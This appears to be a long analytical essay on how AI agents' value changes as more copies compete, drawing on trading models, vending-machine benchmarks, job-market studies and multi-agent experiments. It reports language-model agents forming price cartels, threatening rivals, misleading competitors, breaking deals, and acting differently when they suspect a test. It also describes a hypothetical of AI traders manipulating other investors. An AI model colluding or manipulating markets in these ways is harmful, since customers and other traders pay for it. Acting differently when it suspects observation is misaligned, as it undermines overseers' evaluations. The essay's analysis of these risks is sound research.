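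The second mechanism, a shared error in learning, can operate even when noise is heavy. Suppose a cautious order always earns 10, while an aggressive one either earns 40 or loses 16 with equal probability, for an average of 12. A program that maximizes only immediate profit, with a learning rate of 0.1, starts with the correct estimates. A single loss lowers its estimate for the aggressive order to 9.2, so it switches to the cautious order and rarely tries the aggressive one again. The low estimate can persist for a long time because the program gets few new results to correct it. An estimate that is too high gets corrected because the program keeps acting on it. Programs that learn in the same way make the same mistake, and together they earn more than they would by competing.

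In a discussion of *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Yang (2025) framed the question as whether the programs reach the price-trigger equilibrium or an "experience-based" one, in which each trader does what its own past results suggest is best, even if those results are misleading.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), Brown objects to calling any of this collusion, because the word implies a secret agreement and the Wharton paper says there was none. The objection is strongest for the second mechanism, where no program is responding to a rival's cheating, and it may well matter in court. But noise traders lose the same amount whether the programs agreed to hold back or learned to, and the price is equally uninformative.

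Holding back leaves prices less accurate than they could be, but informed AI traders might also push prices the wrong way on purpose. Later research by Dou and Goldstein, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), suggests that these traders could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen. In the earlier example of a share worth $110 but trading at $104, informed traders could keep buying until the price passed $110, wait for positive-feedback investors to raise it to $118, and sell to them. An agent that plans several steps ahead might find this more profitable than stopping at $110, and those investors would lose money when the price fell back.

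### One vending machine or three

Language models can also negotiate directly with their rivals. The company Andon Labs tests this with simulated vending machines. In the solo test, *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs one machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers online, bargains with them by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Its score is its final bank balance. In *Vending-Bench Arena*, several agents run machines at the same location and may trade or make deals with one another, but each has its own score.

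Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports average balances for three models in two tests. Each model ran alone six times, and all three then played in the same four Arena games.

| Model | Balance alone | Balance in the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

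None of the three agents colluded, so this is a rare direct comparison of an agent's score in isolation with its score under competition. The average balance fell by 22 percent. If the prize at the location had been fixed, like the hidden 100 in the first section, each agent would have earned about a third as much. But their combined balance of $26,554 was much higher than any of them achieved alone.

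One likely reason is that the agents still earn far less than the location could yield. Epoch AI, a research group, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the solo test. GPT-6 Astra, which outscored all three of these models, reached only $15,515. Agents that leave so much money unearned take less from one another, so better agents might lose a larger share of their solo scores.

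The comparison has other weaknesses. The rivals were different models, not copies, so the comparison does not measure v(3) for any single model. It also depends on Arena agents starting with the same $500. With so few runs, chance could explain some of the differences, especially the $1,141 for Opus 5.5. Other models' solo averages on the leaderboard have margins of roughly $400 to $2,100.

### Price agreements and betrayals

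Earlier Arena games had more collusion. Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel and raised the price of bottled water to $3, as Tangermann reported in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Claude World, an unofficial site, says Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals and that standard items cost $2.50 under the agreement. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and sold them sweets at a markup when they ran short.

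Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) described a game in which Opus 4.8 accepted a price agreement and raised its main drink prices by about 34 percent. It often threatened rivals by email with a price war if they charged less, the same punishment that Q-learning programs discover by trial and error. The incentive to break the agreement was strong because customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest machine.

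In five games between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 initiated all the collusion, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 4.8 sometimes accepted, while GPT-5.5 refused every invitation, although it had joined price cartels in earlier tests. Fable 5 still finished last. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap that large would still arise by chance about one time in ten.

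The agreements were also fragile. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes games between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered colluding about thirty times in the September games and decided against it each time.

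A newer model is therefore not reliably more or less likely to collude. These games also can't show how much cartels add to profits, because the models changed along with the amount of collusion. Running the same agents with and without the ability to email one another would test this directly.

### Who pays for a high value curve

Suppose three agents together sell 100 cans a day at $2.00 each, and each can costs them $1.00. They agree to raise the price by 34 percent, as Opus 4.8 did, and sales fall to 80 cans. Their combined profit rises from $100 to $134 a day, or from about $33 to $45 each. The customers who still buy pay $54 more in total, which is more than the $34 the agents gain, and others go without a drink they would have bought at the old price.

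Agents that collude gain at others' expense, but their bank balances don't show this. Their scores would resemble those of agents whose work is not rival, such as the translation agent in the first section, which takes nothing from anyone. A developer who looked only at the balances would therefore conclude that the colluding agents cope well with competition. In Kyle's market, if ten copies collude instead of competing, noise traders' losses rise from 0.287 to 0.5 in units of s, and the price reveals less about the asset's value.

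A falling value curve can also mean that customers are better off. A vending machine with no rival can charge more than a competitor would allow, so its score when run alone may include that extra profit. Some of the money the three models lost in the September games may have gone to customers through lower prices, but we can't tell how much from the balances alone.

### Whether this would happen in real markets

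Outsiders are the main obstacle to collusion in a financial market. Suppose ten copies collude perfectly in Kyle's market, and one trader with the same information enters but does not collude. That trader in effect faces a single rival and earns 0.236. The ten copies split another 0.236, so each earns 0.024, a tenth of what the outsider earns. If all eleven competed, each would earn 0.025, so one outsider is enough to eliminate the copies' gain from colluding.

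Collusion should therefore be difficult in markets where anyone can buy the agent. The decline of published trading signals fits this, since traders who already knew of a signal could not keep newcomers out. Collusion is more plausible if only a few firms have the necessary data, or if one AI company supplies nearly everyone. A company that trained its agent to maximize the combined profit of all its users would coordinate them through the product's design, and the copies would not need to exchange messages.

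Collusion can also fail when traders learn differently. The shared learning error disappears if one trader uses a better method and discovers that aggressive orders pay. This is less likely among copies, which may all learn in the same way and make the same mistake, but a single owner could still profit by modifying one copy.

Learning to collude also takes time. The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied needed hundreds of thousands of rounds before their strategies stabilized. At one decision a minute around the clock, half a million rounds would take nearly a year, and rivals would probably change their software before then. Developers could train agents in simulations instead, but the agents would then have to collude with rivals they hadn't trained with. Language models avoid the delay because their training already covers cartels, so they can propose one on the first day.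 Their emails also leave evidence that a regulator could read, unlike a Q-learning program's table of estimates.

The vending games are less clear evidence of how language models would behave in real businesses, because the models often know they are in a simulation. Opus 4.8 went along with one price agreement partly because it believed the simulation allowed it, but declined another because it was probably against the rules. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026), a founder of Andon Labs, said this makes it hard to tell how an agent would treat real customers. The problem persists in newer models. In November, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the benchmark's paper, including how the benchmark models demand. Claude suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap, placed only small orders and ranked 12th in the solo test. Knowing about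 the test could make an agent more willing to collude, since no real customer suffers, or less willing, since someone may be watching.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that stations with a few nearby competitors earned higher margins after adopting pricing software, but only once all of those competitors had adopted it too. A trial at one station would have missed the effect. The researchers inferred which stations used the software from changes in their pricing, and could not observe how it worked. Collusion is also much easier among petrol stations than on a stock exchange, because stations post their prices publicly, face the same few rivals every day, and rarely see a new competitor open nearby.

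## The same effect outside finance, and where it is absent

Share traders, vending machines and petrol stations compete for *rival* payoffs, where whatever one takes leaves less for the others. Many other tasks are *redundant*, meaning a second copy repeats work the first may already have done, or *complementary*, meaning a second copy makes the first more useful. A copy's score when tested alone overstates what many copies are worth on rival and redundant tasks and understates it on complementary ones.

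### Getting cited first by an AI

When a shopper asks an AI search engine for a good keyboard, the engine retrieves product pages and writes an answer that cites some of them. Some sellers rewrite their pages to get the AI to cite them first. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of doing this, such as adding statistics, simplifying the language or putting a summary for the AI at the top. Most earlier tests had changed one page at a time, but *C-SEO Bench* varied the number of competing pages that used the same method, from one to ten.

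The summary worked best. With GPT-4o mini writing the answers, it moved a product page up by an average of 0.36 places when no other page had one. The gain shrank steadily as more pages added summaries. It approached zero when all of them had, because one page can rise only if another falls.

Sellers would still have a reason to add the summary. Suppose a page with the summary is 4 percentage points more likely to rank above any given page without one. The table shows what this would mean for one page among ten.

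| Other pages with a summary | Change in rank without a summary | Change in rank with a summary | Benefit of adding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.36 | 0.36 |
| 5 | −0.20 | +0.16 | 0.36 |
| 9 | −0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |

The benefit of adding a summary stays the same however many rivals have one, because a page without one ranks lower. Once all ten pages have a summary, they return to their original positions, and any seller who removes theirs drops 0.36 places. In the Grossman-Stiglitz model, by contrast, an informed trader's advantage over uninformed traders shrinks as more traders buy the information.

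However, only three of 54 combinations of rewriting method and subject area gave a statistically reliable improvement, and none did when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the answers. Moving a product page to the top of the list that the AI reads raised it by 2.77 places, far more than any rewriting did. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the gain shrinks as more sellers adopt these methods than that the gain is large.

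### Cover letters

Job applicants also compete for a limited number of jobs, but AI-written cover letters affect what employers can learn about applicants as well as who gets hired. Tailoring a letter to a job used to take effort, so a tailored letter was evidence that the applicant was serious and capable. If software can tailor every letter, employers learn less from each one.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short projects. Before people widely used language models, a letter one standard deviation more tailored than average helped an applicant as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted completion.

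In April 2023 the website gave some paying members a tool that writes a tailored letter with one click. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) compared workers with and without access to it. Using the tool made letters 1.31 standard deviations more tailored. But the link between how tailored a letter was and whether an employer contacted the applicant to talk weakened by 52 percent, even though the tool wrote only 17 percent of letters.

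By these estimates, the tool's extra tailoring would have raised an applicant's chance of a callback by about 0.65 percentage points, from a base of 7.4 percent, if employers had kept responding to tailoring as they did before. With the weaker link, it adds about 0.31 points. Someone who tried the tool before anyone else had it would have gained close to the larger amount. This rough calculation assumes the link between tailoring and callbacks was causal and ignores every other quality of the letters.

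Comparing users with non-users would not show this loss, because tailored letters lost value for both groups. Cui and colleagues estimate that access to the tool raised the chance of a callback by 5.2 percent, though the result did not hold up under their own checks. Even if the estimate is correct, it measures only how much better users did than non-users after the tool had already changed the market.

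For letters written without the tool, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 36 percent. This looks like a spillover onto people who wrote without it, but some of them may have used ChatGPT instead. Employers also gave 22 percent more weight to workers' reputation scores from past jobs, which could make it harder for newcomers to get started. Cui and colleagues found no change in the total number of hires, as one would expect if the tool mainly affected who got the jobs.

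Galdin and Silbert simulated a job market in which cover letters gave employers no information about applicants. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Workers as a group lost about 4 percent of what they gained from the market, while employers gained slightly because wages fell. The link between cover letters and callbacks weakened by only about half in the months that Cui and colleagues studied, so the effects in that period were probably smaller.

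### Agents that crowd a shared resource

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource with room for only some of them, such as a charging station. Most agents used small, old language models to predict demand from its recent levels. The simplest agents flipped a weighted coin. The most sophisticated group combined different models, adjusted its behavior after wins and losses, and formed factions.

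Sophistication made overload more common when there was room for fewer than about half the agents, and less common when there was room for more than that. With room for only one agent, the most sophisticated group overloaded the resource in 91.5 percent of rounds. Seven agents that each chose "go" at random with a one-in-seven chance would overload it in only 26 percent.

But Johnson set the coin's odds using the resource's capacity and the number of agents, which the other agents did not know. The comparison therefore partly measures the value of that information. The scoring also counts holding back as a win when the resource is overloaded. When there was room for only one agent, the most successful type won 84 percent of rounds, but at least 76 of those 84 percentage points came from staying away, so the win rate is a poor measure of how much of the resource an agent obtained.

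*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) describes a similar game with commercial models, in which every agent was told the capacity and the number of players. With four agents and room for two, larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8 percent. Both did much worse than chance, since agents deciding by coin flip would have overloaded it in 31 percent. The paper warns that the runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities assigned to the agents, so it is uncertain whether larger models do worse than smaller ones. In groups of three with room for one, cautious agents overloaded the resource in 25 percent of rounds and optimistic ones in 89 percent.

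An experiment with newer models shows more clearly how agents that are alike waste capacity. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), nine agents each had one job and a last chance to send it to one of two servers. Server A had room for six jobs and server B for two. All nine agents saw the same record, which showed that server A was working again after a failure.

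With four of the five models tested, nearly every agent chose server A, so about six of the nine jobs succeeded and server B stood idle. Agents using the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favored B, the smaller server, and completed 4.9 jobs on average. The two servers had room for eight jobs, so one had to fail. When all nine agents chose A, two more jobs failed only because the agents had made the same choice.

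| Copies | Jobs completed if all choose A | Success rate per copy | Jobs completed if spread well | Success rate per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 6 | 6 | 100% | 6 | 100% |
| 8 | 6 | 75% | 8 | 100% |
| 9 | 6 | 67% | 8 | 89% |
| 16 | 6 | 38% | 8 | 50% |

An agent tested alone would get a perfect score for choosing A. So would each of up to six copies, because copies don't compete for a limited resource until demand exceeds its capacity. Ezaki and colleagues confirmed this with two models, finding that sending every job to A did no harm when only six were waiting.

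The researchers then gave each agent a different random number, without saying what it was for. The average number of completed jobs rose from 6.0 to 7.25 with GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5.0 to 7.25 with Gemini. When every agent in a group saw the same number, the averages were 5.1 and 5.5, so the improvement came from giving agents different numbers. Agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the numbers and all kept choosing A.

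### Repeated attempts at one problem

If one owner runs ten copies on the same problem, no copy takes anything from the others. But the owner needs only one correct solution, so later copies often repeat a success. If each attempt has an independent chance p of succeeding,

chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table uses a 20 percent chance of solving a problem. Its last column keeps this average, but the agent can never solve half of the problems and solves the others 40 percent of the time.

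| Attempts | At least one success, independent attempts | Added by the last attempt | At least one success, half the problems impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20 points | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 16 points | 32% |
| 5 | 67% | 8.2 points | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | 2.7 points | 50% |
| 20 | 99% | 0.3 points | 50% |

Total value rises with every independent attempt, but each attempt adds less than the one before. If a solution is worth 100, ten copies are worth 89 together, or 8.9 each. So the value per copy, v(n), falls steeply even though each copy is as likely to succeed as it would be alone.

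The last column shows the effect of correlation. When copies fail on the same problems, further attempts add little. The correlation between attempts in that column is 0.25, so by the earlier formula the effective number of agents can't exceed four. But four independent attempts would succeed 59 percent of the time, not 50, because the formula describes the average of many answers and is only a loose guide to the chance that at least one is right.

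Real attempts can overlap much more than this. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a model try to fix real software problems up to 250 times each. It fixed 15.9 percent with one try and 56 percent with 250. If every try had been independent, with the same chance of success on every problem, five tries would have been enough to reach 56 percent. The gain also depends on recognizing a correct answer, which is easiest when software can check it, as with code and formal proofs. Without such a check, the owner may have a correct answer among the 250 and not know which one it is.

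A checked proof is just as useful however many agents could have found it. A second proof may add little, but it doesn't make the first less useful. However, only one agent can get credit for being first, and competition for that credit can attract too many copies. Suppose a proof is worth 100, and each attempt costs 2 and has a 20 percent chance of success. A single owner would stop at 11 copies, because the twelfth would add only 1.7 in expected value. If separate owners race for a prize of 100, about 50 copies will enter, as with the hidden prize in the first section. The 39 extra copies cost 78 and raise the chance of a proof from 91 to almost 100 percent, which is worth only 9.

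In software security, a bug fix is just as useful when ten agents find the bug, but keeping the bug secret offers less protection. Developers of the free operating system Linux used to keep reports of security bugs private until a fix was ready. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) reports that AI tools now find the same bugs so quickly that secrecy only delays the fix. Bugs found with AI therefore go through a public process. The new rules arrived with Linux 7.4, according to *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026).

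### When copies help one another

Shared standards make each copy more valuable as others join. Suppose an agent can arrange meetings only with agents that use the same message format, and each agent it can reach is worth 1 to its owner. A copy measured alone scores zero. With n copies, each can reach n − 1 others, so the value per copy is v(n) = n − 1 and the total is V(n) = n × (n − 1). Ten copies are worth 90 in total, and a hundred are worth 9,900. In practice the gain would level off, because nobody needs to meet everyone.

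Similar models can also coordinate without a written standard. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that had to make matching choices without communicating, and they did better when their partners came from the same family of models. The similarity that sent nine jobs to one server helps when the aim is to choose the same thing. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) had copies of the same model play each other in seven types of two-player game, and copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint result in five. Across the models tested, the hardest games were those in which the two copies had to act differently.

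Copies can even help one another in financial markets. *Herd on the Street* (Froot, Scharfstein and Stein, 1992) showed that traders with short horizons can benefit when others do the same research. Suppose a share trades at $100, and research shows that it is worth $110. A trader who can wait until everyone knows this earns $10, and rivals who buy at the same time can only reduce that profit. But a trader who has to sell next week earns nothing if the price is still $100. If other traders do the same research before then and bid the price up to $106, that trader earns $6.

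Short-horizon traders therefore want to learn what others are about to learn, while long-horizon traders want to know what nobody else does. Froot and colleagues found that short-horizon traders may even study information unrelated to the company's value, because it is profitable if enough others trade on it too. An AI trading agent that its developer judges on two weeks of profits, as in Alpha Arena, has a short horizon. But only copies that buy after the agent help it. Copies that buy at the same moment still raise one another's costs, and the last to buy may be unable to sell at a profit.

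### A test for any task

One can classify a task by deciding whose gain matters and exactly what that person wants from the agent, then imagining that someone else starts running a copy on the same task.

1. Does the first owner's gain change? If it falls, the task is rival. If it rises, the task is complementary.
2. If the gain stays the same, would the second copy's result still be worth having after the first had succeeded? If not, the task is redundant. If so, the copies are independent, and the isolated score applies to each of them.

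| What the owner wants | What a second copy does | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| A reward for being first to report a bug | May report it sooner | Rival |
| The bug fixed | Finds the same bug | Redundant |
| A meeting with someone who also uses the agent | Makes the meeting possible | Complementary |
| A private letter translated | Translates somebody else's letter | Independent |

The answer can change with the number of copies, so both questions are worth asking again for the number likely to be in use. Six copies sending jobs to server A do not affect one another, but a seventh makes the task rival. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026), a theoretical paper about AI models that advise many people at once, contains a more extreme example. Ten players each pick a number from 1 to 100, and those whose number was picked by exactly four people share a prize of 100. If the copies all pick the same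 number and nobody else does, they win 25 each when there are four of them and nothing otherwise. A trial with two copies would suggest that adding copies makes no difference.

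## How to test agents at different levels of adoption

A test can show how an agent's value changes with adoption only if it includes other agents, and developers rarely publish such tests. Companies usually release an AI model with a *system card*, a document describing how they tested the model. In August 2026, Anderson reported in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that system cards contained almost no tests of groups of agents. The exceptions were some basic capability tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and the vending-machine games in Vending-Bench Arena.

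Hammond and colleagues called for more tests of this kind in 2025. They wanted developers to measure how well models cooperate, look for dangerous abilities that appear only in groups of models, and study how closely simulations match real use. They were mainly concerned with safety, so a developer could run all these tests without learning how much each copy earns. To measure this, researchers can vary the mix of agents in a simulated market, randomize adoption across real markets, or simulate customers who choose among competing agents.

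### Changing the mix of competitors

Since the 1990s, researchers have compared trading algorithms in simulated auctions. Each buyer has a secret maximum price and each seller a secret minimum, and a trader's profit is the gap between that limit and the deal price. For about a decade, the best published algorithm appeared to be Adaptive-Aggressive (AA), which Vytelingum introduced in 2006. It beat two well-known algorithms, ZIP and GDX, and later beat human traders.

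*Which Trading Agent is Best?* (Rollins and Cliff, 2020) explains that researchers commonly compared two algorithms by giving each to half of the traders. In other tests, researchers filled the whole market with one algorithm and then the other. *Comparison of double auction bidding strategies for automated trading agents* (Vach, 2015) tried other proportions and found that the AA algorithm's lead depended on them.

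Snashall and Cliff (2019), in *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate*, summarize Vach's figures. AA fell behind ZIP only when five traders in six used AA. The ZIP traders then earned 99.5 percent of the profit available to them, and the AA traders earned 88.5 percent. A test with equal numbers of AA and ZIP traders would have missed this reversal. AA also fell behind GDX once at least half of the traders used AA. When all three algorithms competed, AA did best in 10 of 25 mixes, GDX in 14 and ZIP in one.

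In *Exhaustive Testing of Trader-agents in Realistically Dynamic Continuous Double Auction Markets*, Cliff ran more than 3.4 million simulated sessions. Simpler algorithms routinely beat AA when supply and demand kept changing. One of them improved on the best current offer by a cent whenever it could without making a loss.

Snashall and Cliff tested AA against GDX and two other algorithms at a time, using 32 traders in every possible proportion. In markets where prices changed during the session, GDX earned an average of 93.8 percent of the expected profit and AA earned 90.0 percent. With a different algorithm among the competitors, GDX earned 89.8 percent and AA earned 85.1 percent. Snashall and Cliff averaged across all the mixes to produce an overall ranking, so these figures don't show the effect of adoption. They also give every mix the same weight, including mixes that a real market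 might never reach. A developer who wants to know how an agent performs as it spreads needs the separate result for each mix.

Tests like these are cheap for simple algorithms. Snashall and Cliff ran more than a million sessions and estimated that renting the computers would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. Their algorithms chose each price in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. A language model can take several seconds and costs money each time, so a developer could run far fewer sessions.

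Testing more mixes also does not correct a flaw in the simulator. In most of the earlier simulations, the market waited while each algorithm worked out its next price. Rollins and Cliff built a version in which the traders ran in parallel, so a slow one could miss a deal. In the original simulator, AA ranked first, followed by GDX, ZIP and ZIC, which picks random prices within its limit. In the new one, the order was ZIP, AA, ZIC and GDX. GDX probably fell to last place because it was slow. Snashall and Cliff had found that it took more than ten times as long as its rivals to respond.

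### Finding the mixes that would last

Even a complete set of results does not show which mix a real market would settle on. Researchers can estimate this with *empirical game-theoretic analysis*, which Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald describe in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2024). Researchers choose a set of strategies, simulate each mix many times and enter each strategy's average payoff in a table. Then they look for *Nash equilibria*, which are mixes where no agent would gain by switching strategy while the others kept theirs.

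In an example from Wellman and colleagues, three bidders compete for three items sold one after another. Each bidder offers 30, 50 or 70 percent of what the next item is worth to it. There are ten possible mixes of these three strategies. Bidding 70 percent is always the worst choice, which leaves four mixes to consider.

| Bidders offering 30% | Bidders offering 50% | Payoff to each 30% bidder | Payoff to each 50% bidder |
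|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | – | 36.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 36.9 | 40.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 44.7 | 44.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 51.5 | – |

If all three bid 50 percent, each earns 36.8. The first to switch to 30 percent would earn 36.9. The second would then go from 40.9 to 44.7 by switching, and the third from 44.2 to 51.5. Once all three bid 30 percent, none gains by switching back, so the market stays there. But the first gain is only 0.1, so a small sampling error could hide a second equilibrium in which everyone bids 50 percent.

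The second row shows why a head-to-head contest can mislead. The two 50 percent bidders each earn 4.0 more than the 30 percent bidder, so a contest would rank their strategy first. But either of them would earn 3.8 more by switching to 30 percent. They are ahead only because they face easier opponents. Each has one rival that bids 50 percent, while the 30 percent bidder has two.

A developer can use the same method with "use the agent" and "do without it" as the two strategies. The equilibrium then predicts the adoption share, and the payoff at that share is a better forecast of the agent's value than the isolated score. In the worked Grossman-Stiglitz example, the equilibrium share was about 51 percent. Vach found more than one equilibrium in some of his auctions and mapped which starting mixes of strategies led to each, so the agents that arrive first may affect where a market ends up.

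The main obstacle is the number of mixes. With n interchangeable agents and k strategies,

number of mixes = (n + k − 1)! / (n! × (k − 1)!)

where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. Three agents with three strategies have 10 mixes, and six agents have 28. A hundred agents with ten strategies have about 4.3 trillion.

Researchers can reduce this number by grouping most of the agents into a few blocks. For example, 216 agents choosing among three strategies can form 23,653 mixes. If researchers follow one agent and divide the other 215 into five blocks of 43, with every agent in a block using the same strategy, they need to simulate only 63 mixes. The method still shows what one agent gains by switching alone, because the followed agent does not belong to a block. Wellman and colleagues cite a study that analyzed financial markets with up to 216 agents in this way and found that the error was small compared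 with the markets' ordinary variability, but they warn that the error can be arbitrarily large in the worst case.

The equilibrium also depends on which strategies the researchers included. If someone invents a better one, the market may move away from the predicted mix. The method assumes that agents switch strategies one at a time, but a company that updates its model may change every copy's behavior on the same day.

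### Randomizing adoption across real markets

An experiment in real markets doesn't require a simulator. In a *two-stage randomized experiment*, researchers first assign each market an adoption share at random. They then randomly choose which participants in that market receive the agent.

In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) used this design to study job-placement assistance for young, educated job seekers in France. They offered assistance to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the eligible job seekers in each of 235 labor markets, such as cities.

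After eight months, job seekers assigned to the program were more likely to have a stable job than those who were not. But Crépon and colleagues found that these gains did not last and came partly at the expense of eligible job seekers who did not receive assistance. This displacement was greatest where jobs were scarce and where job seekers competed mainly with other educated workers. The program had very little net benefit.

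An ordinary trial within one city would have overstated the program's value. Suppose an assisted person takes a job that an unassisted person would otherwise have gotten. The assisted group gains a job and the unassisted group loses one, so the gap between them grows by two jobs while total employment stays the same. Comparing unassisted people across cities with different shares of assisted job seekers reveals the loss.

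The same design could show how an AI agent affects people who use it and people who don't. The table uses invented earnings for a market where everyone would earn 10 if nobody had the agent.

| Adoption share | Each user earns | Each non-user earns | User's advantage | Average earnings | Change from no agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10.0 | – | 10.0 | – |
| 10% | 12.9 | 9.9 | 3.0 | 10.2 | +0.2 |
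| 80% | 10.2 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 9.6 | −0.4 |

Users earn 12.9 at low adoption but only 10.2 at high adoption, barely more than if the agent had never existed. Comparing users with non-users within each market would miss this decline, because non-users' earnings fall by the same amount and users still earn 3.0 more than they do. The markets without agents make it possible to measure the spillover on non-users, which grows from −0.1 at low adoption to −2.8 at high adoption.

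In a market of 100 people, total earnings are 1,000 when no one uses the agent, 1,020 when ten people use it and 960 when eighty do. The increase from ten users to eighty lowers the total by 60. Yet any one of those 70 additional users would lose about 3.0 by giving up the agent, so adoption would not reverse on its own.

Comparing outcomes between markets takes much more data than comparing them within a market. Suppose average earnings have a standard deviation of 1 across otherwise similar markets. Researchers would need about 50 markets without agents and 50 at 80 percent adoption for a difference of 0.4 to be twice its standard error. Adding people to each market would help little if the variation came from local conditions that affected everyone there.

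*Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) develops statistical tests for comparing non-users across markets. One of them, which is valid even in small samples, tests the claim that higher adoption leaves no non-user worse off. In the invented example, non-users' earnings fell from 9.9 to 7.2, which a developer making that claim would have to explain.

The best adoption shares to test depend on what researchers want to know. *Causal clustering* (2023) recommends treating everyone in some groups and no one in others if the main aim is an unbiased estimate of the treatment's overall effect. Markets at 25 or 75 percent adoption are less useful for this because they show neither extreme directly. But researchers need them to separate the effect on users from the spillover on non-users, and to trace how the agent's value changes with adoption.

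### When markets leak into one another

A two-stage experiment works only if the markets are separate. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) states this as a formal assumption that treating someone in one group does not affect anyone in another.

Leakage can reverse the result. Suppose agents in the 80 percent markets also take business from the markets without agents and lower earnings there from 10.0 to 9.5. Researchers who compared the two groups would see averages of 9.6 and 9.5 and conclude that the agent had raised earnings by 0.1, when it had lowered them by 0.4 in the 80 percent markets and by 0.5 in the markets without agents.

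This makes the design better suited to agents that book restaurant tables or repairs in one city than to agents that trade shares, because everyone who buys a given share affects the same price, wherever they live. Researchers could randomize adoption separately for each company's shares, but a fund that loses money on one company may sell its shares in another. In August 2007, losses spread between quantitative funds in roughly this way.

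People can also get a similar agent elsewhere, just as job applicants without the built-in letter-writing tool could use ChatGPT. If half of the people in the "zero adoption" markets did this, the experiment would understate the agent's effect. Researchers therefore need to measure actual use as well as the share they assigned.

These experiments are slow and expensive. A company would have to withhold its product from some cities for months, and creating high adoption elsewhere could harm people who never agreed to take part. The French gains also faded, so researchers who stopped measuring too soon could have mistaken a temporary benefit for a lasting one.

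### Simulating customers

A simulated marketplace is faster and puts nobody's income at risk. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026), seven language models competed for ten simulated users. The researchers first scored each model on 500 factual questions. In each round, five of the users asked one question each. Users came to prefer models that had answered them correctly, but occasionally tried others. Six models competed for 100 rounds, and then the seventh joined for another 100.

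Qwen3 had the best score, 60 compared with 43 for the next model. If users had divided their questions among the seven models in proportion to the scores, it would have received 29 percent of them. In the second 100 rounds, with the same seven models competing, it received 58 percent if it had been present from the start but only 36 percent if it had just arrived. DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 had almost identical scores, but after Qwen3 arrived late, DeepSeek received 11.6 percent of the questions and Llama 5.6 percent.

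Kim, Salemi and colleagues conclude that scores from isolated tests can be a poor guide to market share. The direction of the result is plausible, since users who have found a good model have little reason to leave it. But the reported shares have no margins of error, and with only ten users, a few lucky early answers could change the outcome a lot.

Market share also differs from the value curve. It matters to the company that sells a model, but a correct answer is just as useful to the person who asked, no matter how many others use the same model. The simulation therefore measures how developers compete for customers, but not whether copies reduce one another's value to their users.

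In *Market-Bench*, Zheng, Duan and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for scarce goods. Twenty language models each ran a shop with $22,500. In each of six rounds, they bid against one another for a supplier's stock, then set prices and wrote a slogan. The slogan affected which simulated buyers noticed a shop, and buyers chose the cheapest seller they noticed.

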